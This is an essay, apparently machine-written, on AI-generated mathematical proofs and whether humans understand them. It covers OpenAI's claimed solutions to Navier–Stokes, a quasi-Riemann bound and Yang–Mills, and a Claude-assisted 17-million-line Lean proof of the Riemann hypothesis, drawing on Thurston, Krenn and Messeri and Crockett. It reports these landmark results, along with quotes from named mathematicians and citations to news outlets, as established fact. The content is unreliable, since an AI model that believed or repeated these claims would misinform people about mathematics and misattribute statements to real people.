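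Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. One step in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to know why the theorem is true will naturally read the paper, whose argument Lean hasn't checked.

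Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can do this for every program. The result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't rule out people being able to compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how far formal checks can go. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's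 statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof.

That leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't explain why. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. James Maynard, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. That includes Alpöge, who, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

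### Thurston's view of progress

In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He measured their success by whether their work helps people think about mathematics more clearly and effectively, not by how many theorems they produce.

One of Thurston's examples was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem is true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

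Thurston also described what happened when he proved theorems too fast. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and solved several of the main problems within a few years. His papers proved the theorems but assumed a way of thinking that he hadn't explained. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised students not to enter it because they thought he would leave little to solve. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and many others joined the work.

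Tao fears that AI will have a similar effect. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its potential. Tao thinks researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. If he is right, even correct machine proofs could reduce understanding, because people would abandon the slow projects they used to learn from.

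People can, however, study the proofs afterwards. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its release called publication the start of a process and said people would need time to fit the work into existing mathematics. Readers may have one advantage over those who read Thurston's early papers, since they can ask an AI to explain a step as often as they like.

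The zeta function result is the best evidence for this reply. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved the weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8. Less than two weeks after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, unlike other recent proofs by AI. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, who was among those reviewing the work, believed by 22 October that a second manuscript, with the weaker bound of 11/12, was correct, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*.

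But this was a favourable case. The result was famous, so experts dropped other work to read it. The 11/12 proof used techniques that Dunn and a colleague had developed, and people had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read. A result on an obscure problem, in an unedited manuscript, might go unread for years.

### An AI that can explain what it found

Scientists face a similar problem when a model predicts well but nobody can say why. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, give the example of galaxies. Astronomers know the basic forces and can run simulations that closely match observations. To understand how galaxies evolve, they must also grasp which features matter, how they are connected, and how to describe them so that other people can reconstruct the picture in their own minds.

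Mario Krenn and colleagues, in *On Scientific Understanding with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), distinguished three ways in which AI could contribute to this:

- As a computational microscope, it shows people something they couldn't observe. For example, a simulation might show how a protein moves during a reaction that is too fast to film.
- As a resource of inspiration, it comes up with surprising ideas, which people then have to explain and generalise.
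- As an agent of understanding, it reaches a new understanding itself and passes it on to people.

In the first two roles, people still do all the understanding. Krenn's own program Melvin, which designs quantum physics experiments, is an example of the second. It once produced an arrangement that he and his colleagues could not at first explain. When they figured out how it worked, they found a general method they could use in other experiments. The idea resembled one from an experiment in the early 1990s, but they might not have thought to use it without the program.

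For the third role, Krenn and colleagues adopted the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a scientist understands a theory if she can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can see, without calculating by how much, that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

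In one proposed test of understanding, a teacher, who may be a person or an AI, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about what the theory implies in various situations. If the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations, the teacher counts as having understood the theory.

Alpöge's proof would be a good subject for such a test. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar but easier statement. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude could explain this to a number theorist, and a referee could then ask her what would go wrong with a shorter chain, or whether the method would work for some related function. If she could answer without going back to Claude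 or the code, she would have learned more than that the theorem is true.

The test measures what the student has learned better than what the teacher understands. A brilliant student might work out for herself something the AI had only repeated. An AI might also teach an old theory by paraphrasing textbooks, so new results make better tests. And an AI whose ideas were too complicated for any person to learn would fail, however well it understood them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess plans took something like the student's half of the test, but they had to find the right move rather than explain it.

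### Three illusions

*Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (2024), by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, describes three illusions that scientists who rely on AI may be prone to.

The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that you understand something more deeply than you do. A number theorist might read Claude's clear summary of the Riemann proof, know that Lean had accepted every step, and feel that she followed the argument, yet be unable to say why the chain of steps has to be so long. There is good evidence for this illusion in everyday life. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people tried to write out how the devices work. In experiments by Matthew Fisher and colleagues (2015), people who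 had just looked up explanations online became more confident that they could explain unrelated topics. Neither study tested scientists using AI. Scientists may be more careful, as Alpöge was, but they also deal with much harder explanations.

Scientists under the illusion of exploratory breadth think they are exploring all the questions they could ask, when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, points out that computational analysis does not suit every question. Crockett's laboratory uses machine learning to study public discussion on social media. These methods can measure anger in millions of posts, but they can't find the people who got angry, closed the app and wrote nothing, so a researcher would have to talk to them.

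Crockett cites a study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, which compared scientific papers that used AI with papers that didn't, across tens of millions of publications. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but the papers that used it covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This fits Crockett's worry that science could become a monoculture, with a few methods and questions dominating. But scientists may have taken up AI mostly in areas that already had plenty of data, which would narrow the range even if AI changed nobody's choice of question. The study also doesn't show an illusion, because it doesn't show that anyone mistook the narrower range for the whole.

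In mathematics, the tools suit questions that someone can state exactly. A model can look for a proof that no map needs five colours, but it is harder to define the task of finding a better way to think about maps. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Mathematicians could then see which kinds of question the method fails on, and would be less likely to assume that the 372 successes represent the whole subject.

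The third illusion, of objectivity, is the belief that an AI has no point of view, or represents every point of view equally. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AIs ranked as most important. The models learned what matters from existing texts, so they may rank fields too high if people have written a lot about them. The list may still look neutral, because no mathematician was promoting his own field. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a language model's answers to psychological surveys with those of people around the world. The model's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated and rich societies. There is good evidence that models have a point of view, but less evidence of how often scientists forget this.

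Crockett recommends building tools for specific scientific tasks, using open models with clear documentation, continuing to fund research that doesn't depend on computation, and disclosing money from the technology industry. Most of these remedies address the second and third illusions. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure seems to work for the first and takes little effort. A journal could ask authors who used AI to explain their main result from memory, and a supervisor could ask a student to do the same.

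### Understanding that comes late, or never

Nobody yet knows which of these new results people will come to understand. Mathematicians have often had to wait for understanding. For example, Georges Gonthier completed a formal, machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, almost thirty years after Appel and Haken's proof. Gonthier's proof removed the remaining doubts about their result, but a computer still had to go through hundreds of configurations. People have long understood the strategy, which is to show that every map must contain one of these configurations and that none of them can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. But they have no simpler reason why the list of configurations works, and there may not be one.

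If people are only slow to understand the new proofs, they should start writing shorter versions and teaching them to students. They should also be able to predict where a method will fail, and to use it on problems that the AI never considered. If people are not going to understand the proofs, they will cite the theorems without using the ideas behind them, only AIs will extend the methods, and explanations will get no shorter after years of effort.

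The lack of a good explanation doesn't by itself show that people can't understand a proof, because they may not have tried. If an expert needed four weeks to understand the work on each of OpenAI's 372 problems, all of it would take one person about 29 years, or a hundred people less than four months. A hundred people could manage that once, but if OpenAI released as much every month, their backlog would grow even though people could understand every result in it. Some proofs also aren't public, so most experts can't study them. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has shown the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

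OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. These will probably help, but they will reveal little about how well people can understand the rest of the collection, because experts will choose the results that seem most interesting or easiest to follow. It would be more informative to pay experts to study forty of the 372 problems, chosen at random, and give each expert the student's half of Krenn's test after one year and again after five. If the share who passed kept rising, people would just need more time. If it levelled off at a third despite serious effort, the remaining proofs might be beyond people, at least in their present form.

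The Riemann hypothesis may allow a comparison with human work. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, and experts take as long to understand it as they take to understand Claude's, the difficulty probably comes from the theorem. If they understand Masullo's proof in a year but still don't understand Claude's after five, the difficulty more likely comes from how Claude proved it. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because anyone who had learned from Masullo's proof why the hypothesis is true would have much less reason to read Claude's 17 million lines of Lean.
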